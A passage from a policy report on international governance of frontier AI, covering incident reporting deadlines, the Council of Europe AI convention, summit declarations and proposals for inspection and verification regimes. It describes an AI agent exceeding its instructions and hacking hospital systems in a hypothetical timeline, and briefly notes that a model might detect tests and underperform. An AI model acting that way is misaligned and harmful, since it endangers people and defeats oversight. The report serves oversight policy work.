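The OECD published a common reporting framework in February 2025. It has 29 items, such as the date, type of harm and severity, and seven of them are mandatory. The framework can make reports easier to compare, but it won't make them arrive sooner because using it is voluntary and it sets no deadlines.

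### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose a Californian developer that has signed the Code sells a French company access to its model. The company uses the model to run an agent, which goes beyond its instructions.

- Hour 0: The agent breaks into a German firm that manages computer systems for hospitals. Nobody notices, so no deadline starts.
- Hour 9: The German firm discovers an intruder and assumes it is a person. Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law, it has 24 hours to send an early warning to the German authorities.
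- Hour 20: The agent uses stolen passwords to enter a hospital network in Canada. Doctors lose access to some records for a day, but nobody is hurt.
- Hour 30: The developer's staff find out that their model is responsible and block the account. The Code's five-day deadline starts. The two-day deadline doesn't apply, because the disruption is reversible.
- Hour 33: The German firm's warning is due. It describes a break-in by an unknown attacker.
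- Hour 150: The developer's first report to the AI Office is due, more than six days after the attack began.

Until that report arrives, the developer may be the only one that knows an AI agent was responsible. California gets no report because nobody was injured. The Code doesn't require the developer to tell Canada. Canada's institute belongs to the network, but the network's public work concerns testing methods rather than emergencies. The AI Office could warn the Canadians at hour 150, but it could not freely forward the developer's report. That report might also lack the root cause, which the Code lets the developer leave until the final report, due up to 60 days after the incident is resolved.

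A responsible developer would probably call the victims and the authorities at hour 30, so this is only the minimum the rules guarantee. The AI Office could improve on it by asking for a short warning within 24 hours that names the model, explains how to recognise the attack and lists the countries affected. It would also need to agree in advance with other governments on whom to call and what it may tell them. Britain and Canada have already agreed to share information on frontier risks and explore coordinated tests, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), so a Canadian official might currently learn of a European incident from the British government before hearing from the EU.

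### What companies report under the G7 code

The G7 countries and the EU agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, through talks known as the Hiroshima AI Process. Its 11 actions include testing models, reporting their limits and sharing information on incidents. Since February 2025, the OECD has collected reports from organizations on how they follow the code. The first round had 20 reports, including ones from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, several large Japanese companies and a school in South Korea. Meta and xAI did not take part.

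All the organisations answered the same questions, so readers can compare whether each one tests its models before release, has a process for incidents or labels AI-generated content. But most answers are free text about the whole organisation, and the OECD doesn't verify them. An organisation that writes "We test for dangerous capabilities" could have spent an afternoon or three months on testing. Organisations don't have to report test scores for particular models, the level of danger at which they would stop, or a list of their incidents.

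The EU could propose compulsory reporting of a few numbers, such as how many days outside testers had with each new model before release. This would be less ambitious than the proposal Soares attributes to the German Green Sergey Lagodinsky, which is to build on the Hiroshima process to reach a binding agreement that includes the United States and China.

The EU also has a small part in the International AI Safety Report, a review of the research by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The EU nominates one member of the report's advisory panel, as do some 30 countries, the UN and the OECD. The panel comments on drafts, but the writers control the text. The report gives governments a common account of the evidence but doesn't test models or recommend policies.

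### Whether testing changes what companies release

There is reasonable evidence that government testing leads developers to fix their safeguards. The British institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Its testers got hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. They tell the companies what they find, and the head of the testing team says the companies try to fix the problems and report back. He has an interest in saying so, but it would be odd for companies to keep volunteering their models if they ignored the results. A fix prompted by British testing also protects Europeans if the developer uses the same safeguards everywhere.

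The evidence that testing delays or stops a release is much weaker. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public in April 2026, citing its own fears about cyberattacks. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to test the model, but it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the restriction. The network's joint tests can't show whether testing affects releases either, because they were meant to improve testing methods rather than to inform a release.

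Delays could also happen without outsiders knowing, since a company has little reason to announce that a government found its model unsafe. The AI Office is well placed to find out, because it could ask signatories of the Code to state in their model reports the originally planned release date, what outside testers found, and what the signatories changed in response.

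## Negotiating a binding treaty: the Council of Europe convention

The Framework Convention is the first binding international treaty devoted to AI. Unlike testing networks and voluntary codes, it would impose legal duties on any state that ratifies it. The Council of Europe's members negotiated it with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. As of 23 October 2026 it was not in force, because the EU was the only signatory that had ratified it.

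### A late mandate

A Council of Europe committee began work on the treaty in early 2022, while the EU was still arguing over the AI Act. The Commission did not want a treaty that contradicted the Act. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a history based partly on interviews, reports that Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until the member states gave them a mandate to negotiate in November 2022. Serious negotiation started in spring 2023 and ended in March 2024, the same month the European Parliament approved the Act.

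The delay irritated other delegations, but it helped the EU get several of the Act's ideas into the final text, such as duties that increase with risk, telling people when they are dealing with a machine, and supervised environments for testing new systems.

Compatibility with the Act also gave the EU less reason to insist on a strict treaty. If complying with the Act would satisfy the convention, a vague convention would not weaken the EU's own rules. The Commission and many member states, including Germany, France and Spain, preferred wide membership to strict rules.

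### Whether to cover companies

The longest dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The EU wanted it to cover them unless a state opted out, while the United States, supported by the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, wanted it to cover them only if a state opted in. Congress had passed no general AI law, so the Biden administration could promise little beyond what it already required of federal agencies and their contractors. The Americans had no vote on the committee, but they had influence because other governments wanted them to sign.

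The resulting Article 3 requires each party to apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf (Council of Europe, 2024). For all other companies, each party must "address risks and impacts". When it signs or ratifies, it must declare whether it will do this by applying the convention's principles and obligations to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures".

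Hoxtell treats this as a victory for the American side that exempts most private activity. That is a little too harsh, because no party may ignore companies. But according to the Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024), voluntary measures can be enough. A government could therefore meet its duty by asking frontier developers to follow a code they wrote themselves, which is close to an exemption.

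The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed three declarations as of 23 October 2026. Norway will apply the convention's obligations to companies, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. The remaining 18 signatories can wait until they ratify to make a declaration. A party can also change its declaration at any time, so a new government could switch to other measures, the weaker method, without leaving the treaty.

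Companies seem to have expected little from the convention. Companies including Meta, Microsoft and IBM took part, but Hoxtell found that business attendance dropped considerably after the committee released a consolidated draft in July 2023. By then it was clear that the treaty would create no new direct duties for businesses.

### National security, defence and research

The two sides swapped roles on national security. American negotiators wanted the treaty to cover it, partly because that would make it harder for a government that used AI for repression to join and claim respectability. The EU refused because its member states had just insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the convention.

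The EU prevailed, so a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect international law. The convention does cover ordinary police work and dual-use systems whose purpose is unrelated to national security. The Council of Europe's statute excludes national defence, so the convention does not cover it at all, and limits on military AI need another forum.

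The research exemption is narrower. The convention does not apply to systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's tests before the Hugging Face break-in arguably met that condition. If so, a party to the convention would have to address the danger before anyone got hurt. The Commission's narrower theory of the AI Act would not require this.

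### Duties that bear on AI risk

| Provision | What a party must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Article 16, risk management | Have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks throughout a system's life | Each party chooses the method and which systems to examine |
| Article 16, testing | Require tests before first use and after significant changes | Only "where appropriate" |
| Article 16, bans | Assess the need for a moratorium or ban on certain uses | The party may decide against one |
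| Article 25, information | Exchange information on AI that could seriously affect human rights or democracy | No deadline or required content |
| Article 26, oversight | Give independent bodies the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance | No minimum staff or budget |

None of these provisions mentions bioweapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. They can still apply to such risks. For example, an engineered epidemic would violate many people's right to life. But a government that wanted to do less could focus on biased recruitment software and claim to have met its duties.

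The duty to consider bans applies only if a party itself decides that a use of AI is incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Even then, it only has to assess whether to ban or suspend that use or take some other measure. Under the Explanatory Report, governments would reserve bans for unacceptable risks and review those bans regularly. Article 16 also refers to banning uses, so it fits social scoring much better than the training of a model that is dangerous before anyone uses it.

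The drafters came closest to addressing loss of control in the Explanatory Report's passage on decisions that affect human rights. According to the passage, human oversight should, where appropriate, guarantee that a system has built-in constraints it cannot override and responds to its operator. This is a good description of what a safe agent needs. However, the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, so a party could ignore the passage.

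Article 25 may be the most useful provision for frontier models. It covers risks that arise in private companies and in research, despite the treaty's research exemption. If the EU and Canada were both parties, the AI Office could rely on a treaty duty when warning Canada about an AI agent attacking Canadian hospitals. The EU and Canada could agree on contacts and deadlines without amending the treaty.

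The Council of Europe and Britain's Alan Turing Institute developed HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Any country can already use it without ratifying the convention, and Hoxtell reports that a training session in June 2025 drew 100 participants from 30 countries. HUDERIA could help an official examine a welfare algorithm, but it does not replace testing what a frontier model can do.

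### Weak follow-up

Once the treaty is in force, its parties will meet as a Conference of the Parties. The conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text and help settle disputes. It cannot inspect a developer, fine a government or issue a binding judgment. Two parties that disagree must settle their dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means.

Each party must report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done. If the fifth ratification arrived on 10 December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027 and the first reports would be due by 1 April 2029. The conference of the parties will decide what the reports contain, so the first parties to ratify can determine whether governments have to disclose anything useful, such as which models they have tested.

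Amendments to the convention need the approval of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers and the acceptance of every party. A capability threshold in the treaty itself would therefore be nearly impossible to keep up to date. The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues. This route is more practical because countries that want stricter rules could agree on them without waiting for the rest. A party can leave the convention on about three months' notice.

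### One ratification in two years

The European Parliament consented to the convention on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The Council of the EU approved it on 21 April, and the EU ratified it on 15 May at a meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026), 20 months after signing it.

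Ratification changed little for developers in Europe. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the EU carries out the convention only through the AI Act and other EU law. Those laws already set a higher standard than the convention, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The convention does set a low minimum for EU law, so if a future majority repealed most of the AI Act, the EU would have to replace it with something or leave the treaty. Any other benefit has to come from what other countries do.

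The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member. By 23 October 2026 the EU had ratified but no state had, so the treaty still needed four more ratifications. Even if all four had followed the next day, it could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

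In August 2025, Britain and Norway had signed the convention but not ratified it. France had not signed it separately, since the EU signed on behalf of its members. Some websites report otherwise. An update that month to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) claimed that all three countries had ratified and that the convention would enter into force on 1 November 2025.

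The EU's legal position makes the threshold harder to reach. The Council of the EU concluded that the convention overlaps so much with the AI Act that only the EU, not its member states, may join. That rules out 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 members, so the three members needed must come from the other 19. Fifteen of those have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and several very small states.

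Governments can have practical reasons for ratifying slowly. North Macedonia signed in May 2026 and still had to analyse what ratifying would require of its national law, according to the Macedonian news site Meta.mk (2026). Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) summarises a less flattering explanation by the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". In his account, a government earns credit for supporting the first AI treaty as soon as it signs, while ratifying brings only work and scrutiny. Signing has some legal effect, because a signatory should not act to defeat the treaty's purpose, but it does not require new safeguards.

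### Twenty-seven votes

The convention doesn't specify how many votes each party has. The conference must settle this in its rules of procedure, which it has to adopt by consensus within a year of the treaty entering into force. The EU will ask for 27 votes, one for each member state, and the Commission would cast them as a block.

| Other parties | EU share with 27 votes | EU share with one vote |
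|---|---|---|
| 4, the minimum for entry into force | 87% | 20% |
| 20, if every state that has signed ratifies | 57% | 5% |
| 40 | 40% | 2% |

The EU has an understandable case for more than one vote, since a single vote would give it the same weight as San Marino while it represents about 450 million people. With a large block of votes, it could also push through recommendations that brought other countries closer to the AI Act, including on testing and human oversight.

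But the EU could outvote everyone else even if all the present signatories ratified. Britain or Japan would have little reason to join a conference in which the EU could decide every vote, particularly as both fought to keep the AI Act's approach to companies out of the treaty. The demand is also unusual. The UN climate convention, for example, gives the EU one vote for each member state that is a party, but no member state would be a party to this treaty. The conference's recommendations are not binding, which limits the damage, but a government that is already hesitating may not find that reassuring.

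The rules need consensus, so any single party could refuse to give the EU 27 votes. If one does, the Commission should propose that the member states join alongside the EU, which would give the EU side at least 27 votes anyway. Other parties would therefore gain little except time by refusing. A better compromise might be to give the EU its 27 votes but also require a majority of the parties for each decision, so that the EU could not win alone.

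The fallback could also solve the ratification problem, although the Council intends it only for the dispute over votes. If the EU authorised four member states to ratify now, their ratifications and the EU's own would bring the convention into force. The conference could then start work, and countries that took no part in the drafting could be invited to join if all existing parties agreed. But at first the treaty would bind only governments that already apply the AI Act, and other countries might see it as an EU arrangement they have no reason to join. It would be better to persuade Norway, Switzerland and two others to ratify first.

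### What the EU got for a weaker text

Critics think the EU and its partners conceded too much to keep the United States involved. The campaign groups AlgorithmWatch and Access Now argued during the talks that vague duties would turn the treaty into a declaration of principles, and civil society groups warned that most of the danger comes from companies. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us about global AI* calls the rule on companies a "get-out clause" and expresses doubt that later United Nations talks will produce a binding treaty.

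Defenders of the compromise reply that a strict treaty among Europeans would have added almost nothing to the AI Act. They also point to the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention, which is still in use and was flexible enough to attract countries far beyond Europe.

Whether it made sense to weaken the treaty to attract the United States depends heavily on how likely the United States was to ratify it. As an invented example, suppose a strict treaty would cut a certain kind of serious incident by 10% wherever it applied, but would add only countries with 5% of the world's frontier development. It would prevent 0.5% of these incidents worldwide. Suppose a weak treaty would cut them by only 1%, but could also add the United States, with another 75% of development. It would prevent 0.8% if the United States ratified, but with a 10% chance of ratification, the expected figure is about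 0.13%. With these numbers, the weak treaty is better only if the chance of ratification is above 60%.

The chance that the United States would ratify the convention was probably never that high. Treaties usually need the support of two thirds of the Senate, and Congress had not agreed even on domestic AI rules. President Trump has since rescinded the executive order that guided the American negotiators. In November 2025 Hoxtell judged ratification under his administration highly unlikely, and by October 2026 the United States had not yet declared how it would deal with companies under the convention.

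This doesn't prove that the EU should have held out. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, after Trump had taken office, so the convention's appeal did not depend entirely on the United States. Both had wanted the weaker wording and might have rejected a stricter text. But the four governments that obtained the concession, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, have so far signed the convention without ratifying it.

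In future talks the EU could make such concessions temporary. A treaty could cover companies by default and let a party exempt them for five years, after which the exemption would lapse unless the government publicly renewed it. The Explanatory Report states only that parties choosing the weaker method are expected to develop their approach over time, whereas an expiry date would require them to decide whether to keep the exemption.

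## Building an international agreement on the most capable AI

The Framework Convention sets no limit on models' capabilities and has no plan for governments to act together when a model becomes dangerous. In autumn 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face and public warnings from AI researchers and executives, several governments proposed agreements that would fill these gaps. By early December, none had become binding.

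### Summits and UN bodies

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the risks they would not accept, and 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks before the next summit. At that summit, in Paris in February 2025, 61 states signed a statement calling for open, inclusive and ethical AI, including China but not the United States or Britain, according to tv3.lt's *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą*. The statement contained no thresholds for severe risks. India hosted the next meeting in February 2026 as the AI Impact Summit.

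The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise research but don't recommend policy. According to a UN timeline, the panel warned in June 2026 that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to every government. The two bodies could supply evidence and a meeting place for a future agreement, but neither can inspect developers or set limits.

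### The September call

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal in New York on 21 September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is less than a page long and has three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks.
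2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The first request is addressed to companies, but a test is mandatory only if someone can punish those who skip it. The third commits the signatories only to exploring an idea. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the text creates no agency, names no thresholds and sets up no testing regime. It also contains no request to slow down. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed it anyway, and more governments now support the idea of a standing institution.

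Leaders of 20 countries and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, signed the first version of the call. Only eight of the 20 countries were EU states: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. Von der Leyen's signature showed the Commission's political support but does not commit the other 19 EU states. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later and listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among those that had not signed. The call has stayed open for endorsement and later lists include France, so the number of signatories depends on the date of the list.

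### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, most of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which both governments and companies signed. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text. The commitments fall into three groups.

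The first is a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with the non-sensitive results published in one format and stored in a public repository. The second is responsibility. Developers promise to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to have a way of shutting down a model they control, "including during training and internal use". Governments accept that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including when it crosses borders. The third is early warning, including of incidents in which a developer loses control of a model and of signs that serious harm may be coming. As part of this, governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

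The promise on internal use is the most valuable for preventing loss of control, because it covers unreleased models that may fall outside the AI Act. The promise on outside testing is weaker than it looks, because developers will support testing only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives few outside evaluators access could carry on as before. Signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for sharing warnings would help.

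Official and press lists of the signatories differ. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) names six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. The Dutch government lists the same six countries plus Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but only nine companies, leaving out Japan's Sakana AI. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the Élysée told reporters that the leaders of eight countries besides France had attended. Those eight and France are the nine countries on the Dutch list. The Dutch government may have counted every country that attended, or Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone may have signed late. Six is the safer count of countries unless one of those three governments confirms nine.

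OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed. Google, Meta and the Chinese government did not, and neither group is reported to include xAI or a Chinese developer. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but the US government did not sign. Al Bayan also reports that nobody officially represented the EU, although the EU can already fine these companies for neglecting these risks.

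CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said that the Paris Call is weak. That is correct, since the Call sets no shared limits on risk, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. The Commission could provide some enforcement in Europe. It can make a company's commitments legally binding in a systemic-risk case, so it could ask OpenAI and Anthropic to offer their Paris promise on shutting down internal models as part of any settlement over the summer's incidents.

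### A board, an invitation and a team of inspectors

In September Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, suggested a permanent AI safety board along the lines of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), through which governments and central banks monitor the world's financial system. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, discussed this "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts on 22 September. He said it would evaluate models before release to make sure they do what they are supposed to. By 3 December Solomon was calling the board urgent, but he would not say whether it would be created, according to Global News (2026). Pour Demain and its allies asked the EU to back the board in their open letter to the European Council in November, as Uuk reports.

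Von der Leyen has tried a more direct approach, telling the European Parliament on 16 September that she would invite the main frontier developers to discuss how the EU could support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". She also wanted to work with other countries on testing, and was expected to include Canada and Britain, according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses "pacing the frontier" to mean slowing development enough to manage its risks. She can invite developers to talks at once and with little effort. But competitors who agree to slow down can breach competition law, which the Commission enforces, so written guidance on which safety agreements are lawful may be the most useful thing she could offer the companies.

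On 1 December the EU's digital ministers discussed AI safety in Brussels, days after Amodei had published another essay calling for slower development. Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, said that the EU should take a common position and start negotiations on an international agreement. 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026) describes the Hungarian government's proposal for a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. The experts would join developers during training and testing, assess the risks, and slow or stop work on a model if necessary. Tanács doesn't think companies' voluntary promises are enough, though he noted that Amodei also favours bringing in outside experts.

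No EU law clearly gives such a team of inspectors the power to stop training in California. The EU could pass a new law making the team's presence a condition of selling a model in Europe. Before writing that law, it could start with companies that volunteer and learn what inspectors need to see.

The other ministers had different priorities. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reports that France's Anne Le Hénanff said Europe must play an important role in creating a framework, even if some parts of the world consider AI safety their own business. Estonia's Liisa-Ly Pakosta wanted a global understanding on AI propaganda and autonomous weapons. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reports that Poland's minister stressed investment and automated defences against cyberattacks, and that Germany's minister said Europe had to catch up in building advanced models.

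### Three designs

These proposals borrow from three kinds of international arrangement.

| Design | What outsiders verify | Who must join | What the EU can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review, like the Financial Stability Board | Whether each government has adequate rules and applies them | Governments that supervise the main developers | The AI Act and Code of Practice as a first system to review; experience of enforcement |
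| Inspection, like the International Atomic Energy Agency | What happens at particular sites, such as large computing centres | States where those sites are | Evaluators; a legal model for access to weights and source code |
| A treaty that limits development | That nobody trains a model beyond an agreed size or ability | The United States, China and the main producers of AI chips | Influence over the supply of chip-making machines; access to its market |

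The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, after the financial crisis. Its members include the European Commission, the European Central Bank, and finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the United States and China. The board cannot give orders, but its members review one another's rules, and each year it publishes a list of banks whose failure could endanger the whole financial system. National regulators then require those banks to hold extra capital. A similar board for AI could list the developers that need the closest supervision and review how each government supervises them.

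Governments find this design easy to accept because they give up very little, but a good review doesn't guarantee that a company is safe. Credit Suisse was on the FSB's list when it collapsed in March 2023. Solomon also wants his board to evaluate individual models, whereas the FSB does not examine individual banks. To do this, the board would need its own laboratory or help from the network of government institutes that already runs joint tests.

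Støre prefers a comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The agency's inspectors check that states don't divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. They can weigh uranium and look for traces of it, but a model's weights are a file, which a thief can copy without anything going missing. AI inspectors would therefore have to watch the chips that train and run models, and the conditions under which companies test those models.

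The five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers let the IAEA inspect only the civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI agency with the same exemption for the two leading AI powers would miss most frontier development. Inspections limited to declared sites can also miss undeclared work. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme until 1991 while inspectors visited the sites it had declared, and the IAEA gained wider rights of access only afterwards. The EU has experience with such inspections, since its Euratom inspectors have checked civilian nuclear material inside member states for decades and share this work with the IAEA.

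About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked in October for a narrower agency that would set standards for containing models with strong hacking abilities and keep a register of serious incidents. *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (Report, 2026) adds that the scientists want developers to keep such models disconnected from outside networks at first. Disconnection would have directly addressed the cause of the Hugging Face break-in, and an inspector can check a network connection more easily than a model's intentions.

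The strictest design would stop development at an agreed point. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The paper proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the AI Act's threshold for presuming that a model carries systemic risk. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of September 2025 left more room for ordinary development. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. They will almost certainly miss that deadline.

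A limit on training addresses loss of control and haste more directly than peer review or inspection, because countries don't need to race to build systems that none of them may train. It also gives them the most to gain from cheating, since a country that secretly continued after its rivals stopped could gain a lead it would never have had in an open race. Governments are therefore unlikely to accept a strict limit unless they trust the verification, which would have to be much better than peer review requires.

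A fourth possibility is a framework convention, which sets out general duties first and leaves the limits to later protocols. The Canadian think tank CIGI argues for one in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, because governments may be unable to protect their own citizens from risks that begin abroad. But countries can spend years on general duties while models keep improving.

### Verifying computing power and test results

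Inspectors can use the number and type of a site's chips to work out the most computing it could have done. A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. A centre with 10,000 of them could do at most 10^19 a second and would need about 116 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. Training uses perhaps 40% of the chips' full speed, so the run would take closer to 290 days. A centre with 100,000 chips could do it in 12 days at full speed. Inspectors could visit the smaller site every three months and be sure that it had not completed such a run between visits, but they would have to monitor the larger one continuously. Newer chips are faster and shorten all these times.

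Counting chips doesn't reveal how they are being used. A company could train a forbidden model while claiming to answer customers' questions, or split the training among several sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways for states to check one another: security features inside the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. A cheat has to evade every method, which is harder when the methods are independent. If three independent methods each had an even chance of exposing a secret training run, only one run in eight would escape all three.

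The same researchers warn that many of the technical methods don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a serious attempt to defeat them. The methods that rely on people are available now. The EU could therefore start by protecting employees who report a hidden training run, including foreigners who work for a developer outside Europe, and by funding work on the monitoring devices. If the Commission checked companies' claims about computing power, as the open letter demands, those devices would have a first customer.

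Verifying a test result is also difficult because the developer wants to keep its model's weights secret and the tester doesn't want to reveal its questions, which may describe how to make a weapon. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose running the test inside a sealed part of a computer's processor. The developer loads the model, the tester loads the questions, and the hardware signs a statement that this exact model got this score. They built a working prototype with versions of Meta's Llama 3.1.

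A signed score cannot show that the test was sound. A model might detect the test and underperform, or the tester might not have tried hard enough to bring out its abilities. Sealed hardware works best with fixed questions, whereas a realistic test of hacking needs tools, networks and days of running time. This kind of audit would suit a treaty that relied on a few standard tests, backed by human evaluators with direct access to the model.

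### Drafting one clause

The September call's phrase about convening states has no effect until someone writes down when they meet, who calls them and what happens next. Here is one way to do it for cyberattacks, which are easier to test than most other dangers:

1. Threshold. A model crosses the threshold if, with its safeguards off and no human help, it breaks into an agreed test network in at least 10 of 50 attempts.
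2. Measurement. The developer runs the test within 14 days of training any model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and again after every major change. An institute from another member country repeats it and can inspect the records.
3. Notifier. The developer informs its national authority, which informs a secretariat. If the developer isn't based in a member country, the authority of any member where it sells the model does so. Employees can also report a result that their company has hidden.
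4. Deadline. The notice reaches the secretariat within 72 hours of the result, and members meet within 14 days of the notice.
5. Consequence. For 30 days after the notice, the developer does not release the model or connect it to the open internet. Members can extend this to 90 days by a two-thirds majority if the safeguards are inadequate.

The number of attempts affects how often the clause is triggered when it shouldn't be, or isn't triggered when it should be. If the threshold is 10 successes in 50 attempts, a model with a true success rate of 10% would reach it only about 2.5% of the time, while one with a true rate of 30% would reach it 96% of the time. If the threshold is two successes in 10 attempts, the weaker model would reach it 26% of the time and the stronger one 85% of the time. More attempts cost more money, but a needless 30-day delay would cost the developer in the earlier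 example about €500 million.

The consequence of crossing the threshold is the hardest part to negotiate. If it were only a meeting, the developer could release the model before ministers met. An automatic pause would stay in place for at least 30 days even if governments did nothing. The pause also has to cover internal use, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

Much of the clause already has a counterpart in the AI Act.

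| Part | What the Act or the Code has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Presumption of high-impact capabilities above 10^25 FLOP; each company's own limits on dangerous abilities | A limit on abilities that is the same for every company |
| Measurement | A duty to evaluate; the Commission's right to run its own tests | An agreed test, and a second country to repeat it |
| Notifier | The provider tells the Commission; independent experts can raise an alert | Notice to governments outside the EU |
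| Deadline | Two weeks to report passing the compute threshold; 2 to 15 days for serious incidents | A deadline for a dangerous ability that has caused no incident |
| Consequence | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | An automatic pause, and any pause outside the EU |

Article 52 of the Act sets the two-week deadline, which starts when a model meets the compute condition or when the provider learns that it will, so the notice can arrive before training ends. But under the Code, the AI Office may not learn of a dangerous ability until it receives the report on the model, around the time of release. The Commission could ask signatories to send a result showing such an ability within 72 hours. It could also use the exception for warnings in the Act's secrecy rules to tell other governments the model's name, its score and the state of its safeguards.

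The thresholds should be in an annex that members can revise every few months by a simplified procedure, and they should differ for each danger. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons would need secret questions and involve far fewer people. Loss of control has no agreed test, but drafters could use warning signs, such as the kind of deception that developers already have to report in California.

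### Refusals and divisions

The American government has refused to take part in anything of this kind. President Trump, who had called the growing demands for regulation the product of a conspiracy, repeated his opposition to it in a speech at the UN on 22 September. The Commission hopes for more from Congress, because the Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. According to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises, von der Leyen has said that working with Congress offers a chance to discuss global AI governance, though it would take time. Congress could pass a domestic law that made a later agreement easier, but the president conducts treaty talks.

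The United States does sign AI agreements when they concern supply chains. On 15 November, it joined nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, in adopting a declaration on protecting the infrastructure and supply chains behind AI. The Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands were expected to follow (News, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026). The signatories will set up a working group on security, which a European member could use to propose modest safety measures, such as a list of emergency contacts for when an AI agent escapes.

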